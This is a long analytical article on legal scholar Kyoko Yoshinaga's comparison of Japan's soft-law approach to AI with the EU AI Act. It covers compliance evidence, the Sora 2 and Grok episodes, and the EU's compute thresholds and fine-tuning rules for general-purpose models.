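# Kyoko Yoshinaga's comparison of Japan's AI rules with the EU AI Act

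## The two sets of rules and Yoshinaga's part in them

Kyoko Yoshinaga, a legal scholar at Keio University in Japan, compares the country's rules on artificial intelligence with the European Union's AI Act. Yoshinaga argues that a comprehensive binding law like the EU's would not suit Japan, and that general guidelines for AI with binding laws for particular fields work better there. Yoshinaga also holds that the two regimes can work together through shared principles and technical standards, and that Japan can learn from the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models that firms build into many products.

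The comparison uses lawyers' distinction between hard law and soft law. Hard law is legally binding and usually carries penalties. Soft law consists of guidelines, principles and codes that governments or other bodies issue to shape conduct without legally binding anyone. The EU AI Act is hard law, and Japan's best-known instrument, the AI Guidelines for Business, is soft law. Japan has also had a statute on AI since 2025, and several older binding laws apply to AI, though people often conclude that Europe has AI law and Japan has none. The Japanese guidelines match precautions to risk, much as the EU law does.

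### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. As an EU regulation, it binds people and firms in all 27 member states directly, without needing national laws. In *Perspectives on the EU AI Act and Emerging Technology Regulation*, an article for Keio's magazine *Mita Hyoron*, Yoshinaga (2024) says the Act has three purposes: to deal with the risks of AI, create a single market for AI products, and provide legal certainty.

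Yoshinaga divides the Act's subject matter into four groups. The first is prohibited practices, such as social scoring, which means rating people by their social behaviour or personal traits and then treating them unfairly because of the score.

The second group, which most of the Act's provisions concern, is high-risk AI systems, those that could seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. Some are safety components of products already covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. Others are used in one of the eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and democratic processes. Software that filters job applications, for example, falls under employment. A provider, the party that develops a system and puts it on the market,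 can conclude that a system in one of these areas poses no significant risk, but it must then document that judgement and register the system in an EU database.

The third group covers certain systems with lighter transparency duties. People who talk to a chatbot, for instance, must be told that they are dealing with AI. The fourth group, which was not in the first draft of the law, covers general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT. Their providers must supply documentation, among other things. According to Yoshinaga, most AI on the EU market falls into none of the four groups. The Act sets no specific duties for spam filters, for example, and does not cover military or research uses.

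Yoshinaga (2024) sets these groups out in a table in *ブリュッセル効果（？）への対応*, slides for a University of Tokyo webinar on how Japanese firms should prepare for the Act. The groups overlap. Naohiro Furukawa, a lawyer at the AI company ABEJA and a co-author of Yoshinaga's, gave the second half of the talk and pointed out that the transparency duties apply to high-risk systems too. The usual drawing of the Act as a pyramid of risk levels is therefore misleading. A chatbot that interviews job applicants, for example, would come under both the transparency duties and the high-risk duties.

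Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must complete a conformity assessment. This is a check of the system against a fixed set of requirements:

- risk management
- data governance
- technical documentation
- record-keeping
- information for the deployer, the party that uses the system professionally
- human oversight
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) distinguishes two procedures. In the internal procedure, the provider does the assessment itself. In the third-party procedure, an officially designated outside organisation, called a "notified body", examines the provider's work.

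For much of its high-risk list, the EU relies on firms to assess themselves, as Japan does. Among the eight areas of Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require assessment by a notified body, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. A maker of hiring software, for example, assesses its own product. AI inside a regulated product follows the procedure set by the law on that product. But an EU provider has to work through a mandatory list of requirements and risks a fine if it doesn't meet them.

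### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the Act, mostly for practical reasons, before its largest part had begun to apply. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC had missed the Commission's August 2025 deadline for writing technical standards for the high-risk requirements. Firms do not have to follow these standards, but the Commission calls them "decisive for legal certainty" because they set out what companies should do and what authorities should check. Member states were also late in setting up the authorities that would supervise the rules.

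The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It kept most of the timetable but delayed the high-risk rules by sixteen months for the uses in Annex III and by a year for AI in products. The table compares the dates on Yoshinaga's December 2024 slides with the current ones.

| Rules | Yoshinaga's slides, December 2024 | Law as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
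| The original eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties for certain systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI-made intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | did not exist | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in the areas of Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
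| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Two of these dates allow extra time for older products. According to *Objectives, target group and application timeline*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, general-purpose models from before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Generative AI systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as artificial in a machine-readable form.

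The Omnibus tightened the Act in one respect. Since 2 December 2026 it has been illegal to market or use AI systems for making realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or for making child sexual abuse material. It is also illegal for a provider to sell a system without reasonable safeguards if the system foreseeably produces such material. Most of the other changes reduce the burden on firms. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, rather than ensure that it is sufficient. The high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission is to write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

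The delay also means that more high-risk systems will reach the market before the rules start to apply. Those systems stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The high-risk rules, which Yoshinaga describes as the bulk of the Act, do not yet apply. A company that sells hiring software in Paris and Tokyo currently has no high-risk duties under AI legislation in either city. In Paris, it must still follow the Act's prohibitions, including the ban on most emotion recognition at work, and any transparency duties that apply to its product.

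### Japan's three layers

The first layer is the AI Guidelines for Business, which the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published on 19 April 2024. The guidelines merged three earlier documents: the communications ministry's guidelines on AI research and development (2017) and on the use of AI (2019), and METI's guidelines on putting AI principles into practice (2022). They cover developers, who build AI systems; providers, who put them into products and services; and business users, who work with them. Japan's "AI provider" is a narrower term than the EU's "provider", which also covers developers.

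The current version, 1.2, dates from 31 March 2026 and is the third revision in under two years. It added material on the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and of physical AI such as robots. Its ten principles include safety, fairness, transparency and accountability, and an appendix covers how to apply them. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026) describes a risk-based approach, in which precautions should be proportionate to the "impact and probability of hazards". The EU AI Act defines risk in almost the same way, as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

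EU legislators decide which uses of AI are high-risk, and they list hiring among them in an annex to the AI Act. Japanese firms judge the risk themselves, and a poor judgement does not in itself break any law. Japan's guidelines can still gain some force through contracts. In May 2025 the country's Digital Agency issued guidance for ministries that buy generative AI, and Yoshinaga (2025) explains in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* that this guidance applies the guidelines' common principles to government procurement.

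The second layer is the AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed on 28 May 2025 and which took full effect on 1 September. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* calls it a "fundamental law", a type of Japanese statute that sets principles and policy direction without detailed rules for private parties. The act created an AI Strategic Headquarters under the prime minister, with every cabinet minister as a member. It contains no penalties. According to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a law-firm newsletter on Japan's AI legislation, only Article 7 of the act's 28 articles is in substance about companies.

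Article 7 requires companies to try to make active use of AI and to cooperate with government measures. The Future of Privacy Forum treats both as best-efforts duties, but One Asia Lawyers reads the second as a stronger "must cooperate". One Asia Lawyers is the better authority because it goes through the enacted Japanese text article by article, while the Forum relied on a machine translation. Under Article 16, the government also studies cases in which misuse of AI has harmed people's rights, and gives guidance or advice to those responsible. Japanese media have reported that it might publish the names of companies in serious cases.

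This statute is hard to classify as either hard or soft law. One Asia Lawyers classifies it as hard law, though of a very different kind from the EU's. Yoshinaga presents it as a complement to the soft-law approach and stresses that it has no direct penalties. From a company's perspective, Yoshinaga's description seems more accurate, because the Act mainly binds the government.

On 19 December 2025, the Headquarters adopted guidelines under Article 13 of the Act, which set out more detailed expectations for businesses on governance, transparency, safety, business continuity and the interests of people whose data they use. Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026), a law-firm briefing, finds that the guidelines impose no binding duties, set no fixed standard of "appropriateness" and do not mention naming companies. It also finds that many of their elements correspond in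 concept to what the EU AI Act requires of providers of high-risk systems.

The third layer consists of binding laws for particular fields. Under the Financial Instruments and Exchange Act, firms that use algorithms for high-speed trading must register and manage their risks. A law on digital platforms requires their operators to deal fairly and openly with the businesses that depend on them. As Yoshinaga acknowledges, this law does not target AI, but platforms use AI to rank and recommend. The Act on the Protection of Personal Information binds companies that handle personal data, whether or not they use AI. General civil liability also applies, and in April 2026 METI published guidance on how existing law treats damage caused by AI.

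Yoshinaga is right that these laws mean Japan can't be called "hands-off", but they restrict AI less than the length of the list suggests. Some of Yoshinaga's examples loosen restrictions. Japan amended its copyright and personal-data laws to make it easier to train AI models, and its road traffic law to allow highly automated driving under certain conditions. None of the laws Yoshinaga names sets specific duties for AI in hiring or school admissions, which are both on the EU's high-risk list.

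Japan's rules may change. The AI Promotion Act includes a review clause, and when parliament passed it, committees in both houses asked the government to consider risk-based regulation if new dangers appear that existing laws and guidelines cannot handle. The second Basic Plan for AI, which the cabinet adopted on 14 July 2026, commits the government to reviewing the system actively and continuously, "including the AI Act" (Japan's own), and to using its power to investigate more quickly. One Asia Lawyers see the present statute as a starting point for stricter regulation later. That is a reasonable reading, but a review could make the law either stricter or looser. The EU postponed its own strictest requirements in the same month.

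### Yoshinaga's career and texts

Yoshinaga worked from 2003 to 2023 at Mitsubishi Research Institute, a think tank, helping Japanese ministries make policy and rules on information technology and cybersecurity. Yoshinaga later also worked on compliance and risk management in the institute's division that developed AI. According to Georgetown Law's profile page, *Kyoko Yoshinaga*, Yoshinaga then helped to develop the AI Guidelines for Business as a member of METI's expert committee, and sits as an outside expert on the AI ethics boards of several companies, including SoftBank. Yoshinaga is also a co-editor of a Japanese commentary on the EU AI Act.

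Yoshinaga helped write the Japanese rules that the comparison assesses, and advises companies that are supposed to follow them. The *Mita Hyoron* article mentions the committee work and calls it "commendable" that the two ministries joined forces. The 2025 commentary credits the breadth of the expert commission with making the guidelines more legitimate, but does not mention that Yoshinaga was on it. This background puts Yoshinaga in a good position to describe how ministries and companies handle guidelines, but it is also a reason to look for outside evidence on whether the guidelines work.

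Most of the comparison is in four texts. Yoshinaga and Furukawa published a book for general readers, *Responsible AI and Rules*, in May 2024. The *Mita Hyoron* article followed on 5 August 2024 and the University of Tokyo webinar on 11 December 2024. *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, a commentary for the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American research institute, appeared on 17 November 2025. The three 2024 texts predate the AI Promotion Act, so they describe a Japan that governed AI in general through guidelines alone. The commentary covers the Act, but it appeared a month before the guidelines under the Act's Article 13 and eight months before the Digital Omnibus became law.

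## Why Yoshinaga thinks Japan should not copy the EU law

An attendee at the University of Tokyo webinar in December 2024 remarked that some Japanese legal experts wanted AI rules like the EU's, and asked what the speakers thought. According to Tokyo College's *Dealing with the Brussels Effect*, a report on the event, Yoshinaga replied that a comprehensive law of that kind was not suitable for Japan "at this point". That answer, the *Mita Hyoron* article and the 2025 commentary together give five reasons:

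1. Japanese companies follow government guidelines even without penalties.
2. Under a comprehensive law, cautious companies would stop developing AI.
3. Legislators cannot keep up with the technology.
4. The risks of AI depend on where people use it, and existing laws already cover many of them.
5. Japan's population is ageing, so the country needs AI to make up for missing workers.

Yoshinaga's argument depends mostly on the claim that companies follow guidelines. If they didn't, the other reasons would mainly support a careful law. Yoshinaga thinks each country should choose what suits its economy, legal culture and corporate culture, and does not claim that soft law is better everywhere. Because the argument is about Japan, evidence from Japan can test it.

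### Whether companies follow the guidelines

In the 2025 commentary, Yoshinaga writes that companies follow the guidelines to protect their reputation, keep government support, and avoid stricter regulation. Leading firms also sit on the commissions that draft the guidelines, which implicitly commits those firms to the result. Yoshinaga adds that many technology companies were already following the three older guidelines that the government merged in 2024.

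This claim rests on Yoshinaga's long experience with ministries and companies. She reports that people abroad often call Japan lucky, because in their countries "if it's not legally binding, no one follows it". Neither text gives a figure for compliance.

Other sources show how some of these motives work. Tsugihiro Okada and Fumiya Igarashi, lawyers at Baker McKenzie, describe the agriculture ministry's guidelines on contracts for AI and farm data. If farmers buy smart equipment with a government subsidy, their service contracts must follow these guidelines, so a supplier that rejects the guidelines cannot serve those farmers.

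The government is also using reputation more deliberately. Its new code on generative AI and intellectual property asks companies to follow each principle or explain why they don't. In an August 2026 seminar paper on the draft, Masayuki Watanabe of the law firm Miyake noted that the code has no penalties, but the Cabinet Office will publish a list of the companies that accept it. Watanabe also warned that a company cannot simply explain that it has no compliance system, but must also say when it will have one.

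For its *Results of the Business Survey on the AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications surveyed member companies of five industry associations in October and November 2025 and received 120 replies from 112 companies. Of the respondents, 81% said they knew the guidelines, 46% had used them in their work on AI governance, and 35% shared or used them across the whole company. Some companies had based their own AI policies on the guidelines, and one read them through at the start of every development project.

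These numbers are lower than Yoshinaga's statement that "most companies will try to address them seriously" would suggest. They probably also overstate how widely companies use the guidelines, because the respondents belonged to AI and IT associations, one of which exists to promote AI governance. The ministry measured use, not compliance, and its examples of use included mentioning in staff training that the guidelines exist. But a careful company could do what the guidelines recommend without reading them.

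The ministry also asked respondents to pick up to five governance concerns they took most seriously. They picked security 67 times, false information 59 times and bias in AI models 11 times. Companies that comply to protect their reputation will probably start with the risks that would embarrass them, such as a leak that makes the news. Bias is less likely to embarrass them, because a job applicant rejected by biased software may never find out about the bias.

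In March 2026 the same ministry gave its AI governance panel a paper on the year's work, which included complaints about the guidelines from companies and experts. They said that the text was too long, that phrases such as "appropriate" were too vague, and that the guidelines should reach more small firms. One commenter noted that the guidelines were not binding and proposed benefits for companies that follow them. The ministry listed weak motivation among the main problems and suggested an award for best practice. This is hard to reconcile with Yoshinaga's account, in which companies already have strong reasons to comply.

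*Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper for the American think tank CSIS, accepts that soft law may work in Japan because of the relationship between government and industry. But it says that guidelines mainly reduce unintentional risks at large companies, often fail to reach small ones, and do nothing about malicious actors. Yoshinaga's claim is plausible for big, listed Japanese companies, but nobody has shown that it holds for the rest.

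### OpenAI, X and the limits of a request

Yoshinaga extends the claim to foreign companies, which she says could face "operational restrictions or tighter oversight" if they ignored guidelines, but she gives no example. According to the *Interim Report* (2025) by the government's AI Strategy Council and its study group on AI regulation, foreign companies supply most of the generative AI used in Japan, and it can be harder to get them to cooperate.

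OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, and users soon made clips that closely resembled Japanese anime. Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025) reports that within a week the Cabinet Office asked the company to prevent copyright infringement. OpenAI was letting people use characters unless the rights holder objected. According to The Japan Times (2025), the digital minister, Masaaki Taira, said the government wanted OpenAI to ask for permission first and to let rights holders have content deleted.

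heise's *Japan admonishes OpenAI for copyright infringement in AI-generated anime videos* says that the government had no legal basis for these requests, although rights holders could still rely on copyright law. The Decoder reported that Akihisa Shiozaki, a lawmaker in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), suggested an investigation under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act.

On 27 March 2026, OpenAI told CODA, a Japanese anti-piracy association, that it would shut Sora 2 down. CODA's *Receipt of Report from OpenAI Regarding the Termination of the "Sora2" Service* (2026) calls this a milestone in CODA's efforts but does not say why OpenAI made the decision. The shutdown came almost six months after the government's request, so it is weak evidence that the request worked.

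In the second case, people used Grok, the AI tool on Elon Musk's platform X, to make sexualised images of real people. On 16 January 2026 the Japanese government said it had asked X to act and to report its plans. Bernama's *Japan Calls on X to Take Measures Against AI-Generated Sexualised Images* (2026) says the government might issue guidance under the AI law if nothing improved. X had not replied by then, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026), and the minister responsible, Kimi Onoda, said the government would examine "all possible options, including legal measures".

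Grok's developer, xAI, had just restricted the tool. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the company announced the change on 14 January, after widespread criticism and while several other governments were investigating X. Concern for its reputation may well have led xAI to act, as Yoshinaga's account would predict, but the pressure was worldwide, and some of it came from countries with stronger powers than Japan's.

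A direct request from a government ought to carry more weight than a general guideline. Japan acted quickly in both cases, but there is no clear sign that the company changed course as a result. The EU AI Act did not yet ban such images at the time either. EU authorities can now fine a company that refuses to comply, whereas Japan's AI Promotion Act provides for guidance and advice.

### Whether a law would stop companies developing AI

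In the 2024 article, Yoshinaga writes that listed Japanese companies tend to avoid even slight risks, so if Japan suddenly introduced a comprehensive AI law, "no one would want to develop AI". In the webinar answer, Yoshinaga makes the milder claim that a comprehensive law would "likely discourage companies from taking development risks".

This is hard to reconcile with the claim about compliance. If companies already treat guidelines almost as law, a law with the same content should change little. And if they fear damage to their reputation "far more than legal penalties", as the 2025 commentary says, adding penalties to a duty they already take seriously should hardly frighten them.

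The government's *Interim Report* offers one way to reconcile the claims that guidelines are effective in Japan and that laws would hold back innovation. It says Japanese companies are so concerned to obey the law that a new regulation might make them hesitate more than necessary over new research and services. The same conscientiousness would lead them to follow guidelines.

Law differs from guidelines in ways that matter to a conscientious company. The EU sets maximum fines as a share of a company's worldwide turnover, including business that has nothing to do with AI. Regulators and injured people can also go to court over a breach of a binding duty. A company that misreads a statute has broken the law, whereas one that is unsure what a guideline means can choose a sensible reading and explain it.

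This is the best defence of Yoshinaga's position, but if companies are comfortable with guidelines because they can interpret them generously, then "following" them means less than it appears to. The defence also works best against heavy fines and rigid drafting, and gives little reason to reject a short law with modest penalties and clear exceptions.

To show how much companies care about reputation, Yoshinaga's 2024 article describes how nervous they are about leaks of personal data and how carefully they comply with the Act on the Protection of Personal Information. But the Act is itself a binding law of general scope, and Japan has amended it to bring it close to the EU's data protection rules. Yoshinaga does not suggest that the Act made companies stop using personal data.

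Soft law can worry companies too. In January 2026 the Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, objected that the draft code on intellectual property was unclear about which article of the AI Promotion Act it was based on and what would count as an adequate explanation for departing from the code. The federation also wanted companies to be able to use their existing corporate reports instead of reporting in a new format.

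For the communications ministry's 2026 white paper, researchers asked people in four countries whether their company had a policy of using generative AI, either actively or in limited areas. In Japan, 68.9% said yes, up from 49.7% a year earlier, compared with about 82% in Germany, where the EU AI Act applies. This doesn't settle how the EU law affects companies, because using AI is easier than developing it and the law's high-risk rules have yet to take effect. But the prospect of those rules has not deterred German companies from AI, and Japanese companies lag behind even without them.

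### Slow legislation and existing laws

Yoshinaga also notes in the commentary that making and enforcing laws lags behind AI development. According to the *Interim Report*, one reason is that a regulation affecting people's rights must be clear, and legislators need time to work out its scope. The EU's late addition of general-purpose models and its postponement of the high-risk rules fit this explanation, as do the frequent revisions of Japan's guidelines.

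But guidelines can also be slow to write. Businesses were commenting on the draft intellectual property code in January 2026, and the government adopted it only around the end of August. The EU took about as long to pass the Digital Omnibus, which amended a binding law. A statute can also leave technical details to documents that officials can update more easily, so slow legislation may be a reason to keep a law short rather than to have none.

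Yoshinaga's point about context is stronger, because faults in medical devices and trading algorithms call for different expertise, which the regulators for those fields already have. The study group's report lists existing laws that apply to many AI risks. It also describes incidents that ordinary criminal law covers, such as putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos or writing a computer virus with generative AI.

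The same list has gaps. The study group found no law for the risk that people lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match humans across a wide range of tasks. For the risk that someone dies by suicide after becoming absorbed in conversations with an AI, it named only the basic law on suicide prevention.

It also named election law and criminal defamation law as covering AI-made falsehoods about candidates. In July 2026 parliament nevertheless passed new election rules, which take effect in March 2027. People who post AI-generated images and videos during campaigns will have to label them, according to The News International's *Japan enacts new election law mandating AI labels on social media* (2026). Channels Television's *Japan Tightens Social Media Rules For Elections* (2026) adds that the rules forbid users and platforms from spreading false or distorted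 information about candidates. Yoshinaga favours this kind of targeted binding law, but its passage also suggests that the older laws were not enough.

Liability may be another gap. In November 2026, a government panel began discussing who should be liable for harm caused by AI, according to Nippon.com's *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026).

The argument from context also works less well against the EU AI Act than against a law that treats all AI alike, because the Act itself sorts systems largely by use. Yoshinaga can fairly object that the Act applies one list of requirements to fields as different as schools and border control. In a sector-by-sector system, however, somebody has to notice the fields that no sector law covers, such as hiring. The study group mentioned concerns about AI that screens job applicants unfairly and recommended that the government find out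 more.

### An ageing country that needs AI

Nobody in this debate disputes that Japan has too few workers and that AI could help, but lighter rules won't necessarily lead to more use. Japan had no general AI law in 2024, yet official figures from that year, cited in the *Interim Report*, show that only 9.1% of individuals in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 34.6% in Germany.

Distrust may be part of the reason. The report also cites a 2023 survey of 620 people in Japan who were undecided about using generative AI or did not want to. When asked what would change their minds, 22% chose a system for monitoring and auditing AI use, and 22% chose rules on privacy and data leaks. More regulation could lead these people to use AI.

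### Support for and against binding rules in Japan

Others at the webinar agreed with Yoshinaga. Toshiya Jitsuzumi, a professor at Chuo University, opposed a comprehensive law because AI mostly increases existing risks and seldom creates new ones. Naohiro Furukawa, Yoshinaga's co-author, thought that existing laws could deal with the problems and that rules for AI alone were unjustified, because the law should treat a harmful false statement, for example, the same way whether a person or a machine wrote it. Fumiko Kudo of Osaka University also preferred sector laws, but wanted a statute on sharing information about serious incidents.

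Jitsuzumi's distinction is useful, but it doesn't rule out new laws. People could make fake sexual images long before Grok, but the same kind of harm became a much larger problem once anyone could make them in seconds. That can be reason enough to regulate the tool as well as its users.

No one on the panel argued for an EU-style law, but some in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) had wanted binding duties. In February 2024 an LDP project team outlined a bill that would have required businesses to notify the government about advanced AI systems and report on them. CSIS suggests the team was less worried about harm in Japan than about criticism from abroad if Japan had no such law. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 left out the notification and reporting duties.

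The public seems less satisfied with the present rules than the panel was. The *Interim Report* cites a KPMG survey of 17 countries in which 77% of Japanese respondents said AI needs regulation. Only 13% thought current rules and laws made AI safe to use, the lowest share in any country surveyed. In a separate survey of 4,000 people in Japan, 66% wanted the government to strengthen legal measures against the misuse of AI.

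These answers are evidence against the idea that the Japanese public trusts voluntary compliance, but they don't show that people want the EU model, since someone who wants "regulation" might be happy with a few sector laws. Amber V's *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (2026) reports that members of the public were also sceptical of the new intellectual property code because it is not binding.

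### When Yoshinaga would accept binding rules

Yoshinaga does not oppose hard law in every case, and writes in the 2024 article that regulation will be necessary for military AI, for government use of AI, and if AI advances to AGI. It will also be "unavoidable" if companies stop following the AI Guidelines for Business and their conduct actually harms people and society.

Japanese ministries already use AI. As an example of what can go wrong, the study group's report describes an automated fraud-detection system at Michigan's unemployment agency, which had an error rate of 93% over two years and falsely accused 20,000 people. Japan has so far responded with guidelines for its ministries, which Yoshinaga describes in a 2025 commentary without calling for a law. Copying the EU AI Act would not help with military AI, which the Act does not cover.

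At the webinar, Yoshinaga agreed with Jitsuzumi that "strong AI", or AGI, would call for regulation, but it would be hard to tell when AI had reached that point. The two also seem to mean different things by the term. Jitsuzumi spoke of AI with self-awareness, which no one knows how to test for. In the 2024 article, Yoshinaga describes strong AI as performing a wide range of intellectual tasks and counts ChatGPT as a step towards it. By that definition, strong AI could be much closer. Yoshinaga doesn't give a test for it or say who would decide.

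In the 2025 commentary, Yoshinaga suggests that it may be worth reviving the principle of controllability as AI systems become more autonomous. This would not have to wait for AGI. Japan proposed the principle to the G7 in 2016 and included it in its 2017 guidelines on AI research, instructing developers to "pay attention to the controllability of AI systems". It is not one of the ten principles in the current guidelines. Reviving it would address the one risk for which the study group found no law, but "pay attention" is a weak instruction for such a serious risk, and the principle would still be voluntary.

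The condition about companies has two parts, non-compliance and actual harm. Japan is not set up to measure non-compliance. The ministry cannot tell from its survey whether companies have stopped complying, because the survey never established how many complied before. Harm is easier to see, but a government that waits for it acts only after people have been hurt.

In May 2025 the minister then in charge, Minoru Kiuchi, told a parliamentary committee that the government would use its investigative power under the AI Promotion Act where existing laws fell short. According to Kokkai Marugoto Navi, an unofficial guide to parliamentary debates, Kiuchi gave no criteria for moving from an investigation to new legislation. Yoshinaga doesn't give any either. In the commentary, which is more cautious than the earlier article, she writes that the government "may need to take further steps" if soft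 law cannot ensure responsible AI.

The government may not wait for clearer criteria. Nippon.com's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* reported on 27 November 2026 that the country is to add penalties to its AI law. That alone would not create an EU-style regime. Penalties for refusing to cooperate with an investigation, for example, would leave the guidelines voluntary and would fit the "further steps" that Yoshinaga has in mind. But if the penalties applied to how companies build or use AI in general, the government would no longer be relying on the voluntary compliance at the centre of Yoshinaga's case.

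## How each side treats general-purpose AI

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal sorted AI systems largely by their intended purpose. A large language model does not fit this scheme because it has no single purpose. One company can use it to build a hiring tool, and another can use it to build a recipe app.

In the 2024 article, Yoshinaga explains that scientists warned of a loophole for general-purpose AI models. Organisations including the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argued that the law should cover these models, and the EU added a separate chapter on them. After listing the chapter's main duties, Yoshinaga writes that this "serves as a reference for our country as well".

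The article doesn't specify which duties Japan should borrow, or whether they should be binding. The EU's reason for adding the chapter also poses a problem for Yoshinaga's own case, because the argument that risks depend on context is weakest for a model that people use everywhere. A medical regulator can examine a diagnostic tool, but it is not the obvious body to check whether the underlying language model could help someone build a weapon.

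Yoshinaga describes ChatGPT as progress towards "general-purpose AI (AGI)", which conflates the models that the EU regulates with artificial general intelligence. In a note a few lines later, Yoshinaga cautions that generative AI is "not equal to AGI, but merely a step toward AGI". The difference matters because AGI is one of Yoshinaga's conditions for binding rules, while the EU's chapter covers models already on the market.

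### What EU law requires of model providers

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties:

- keep technical documentation on the model and give it to the authorities on request
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rights holders' refusals to let others mine their works for data
- publish a summary of the content used for training

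The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that companies that build on a model need to understand it to meet their own duties. For example, the maker of a hiring tool cannot properly document the tool's accuracy if it knows nothing about the model inside.

Yoshinaga listed these duties in an overview table at the December 2024 webinar, but Naohiro Furukawa, the ABEJA lawyer, presented them in detail. According to his slides, the technical documentation covers many details, including the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data, training time and estimated energy use. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

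Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't need the representative or the first two kinds of documentation. Under the Commission's strict definition, a licence that forbids commercial use isn't open-source. Open-source providers still need a copyright policy and a training summary, because publishing a model doesn't reveal the data it was trained on.

The Act imposes stricter duties on providers of models with systemic risk, its term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. According to Tokyo College, Fumiko Kudo of Osaka University gave examples at the webinar: making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, losing control of an autonomous model, and spreading discrimination or misinformation on a large scale. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks,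 report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattacks. These duties also apply to open-source models.

### The compute thresholds

The guidelines use training compute to decide which duties apply. Their thresholds are set in FLOP (floating-point operations), the total number of arithmetic steps in training. At a May 2025 webinar, Kazuhiro Yoshinaga of the electronics company NEC (no​t Kyoko Yoshinaga) compared this total to a car's odometer. FLOPS measures operations per second, like a speedometer. He warned that many articles confuse the two, according to Tokyo College's report on the event.

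A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that much compute. The test is only indicative. A model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, while an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose even if its training took less than 10²³ FLOP.

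The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this level or learning that the model will reach it, which can be before training starts. The provider can try to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. But it can't use its safeguards to avoid the stricter duties, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of meeting those duties.

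Compute is a convenient measure because companies plan it in advance, but it is a limited indicator of danger. Muneki Nemoto of the telecoms company NTT told the May webinar that better algorithms can change how much compute a model needs, and that the link between training volume and social risk is poorly understood. Kenta Oono of the AI company Preferred Networks added that models can also perform better by using more compute when they answer. The guidelines also allow a developer that trains a small model to imitate a large one (distillation) to leave out the compute used to train the large one.

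The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy", and it can designate a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or its number of business users. The threshold therefore works better as a first filter than as a definition of a dangerous model.

### When fine-tuning makes a company a provider

Many companies fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on their own data. Under the guidelines, a company normally becomes the provider of the modified model if this training uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original.

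Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Another company then fine-tunes the whole model on 100 billion tokens. For this common type of model, the compute estimate in the guidelines is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

| Quantity | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
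| Normal threshold for the second company | one third of the original training | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × 70 billion × 100 billion | 4.2 × 10²² |
| Fallback threshold | one third of 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² |

The original model is general-purpose but below the systemic-risk line. The second company's fine-tuning uses only 2% of the compute that would make the company a provider. The company would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to cross the normal threshold.

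If the second company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, for example because the developer has kept the amount of training data secret, the fallback threshold applies instead. The same fine-tuning exceeds that threshold, so the company becomes a provider.

This result is odd, but its consequences are limited. The company has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. The guidelines also accept estimates with a 30% margin of error, so a company that can find rough figures for the original model can avoid the fallback.

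If the original model has systemic risk, the fallback threshold is a hundred times higher, at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that doesn't know the original compute can therefore do far more training on such a model than on an ordinary one before it becomes a provider. Once it becomes a provider, however, it also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

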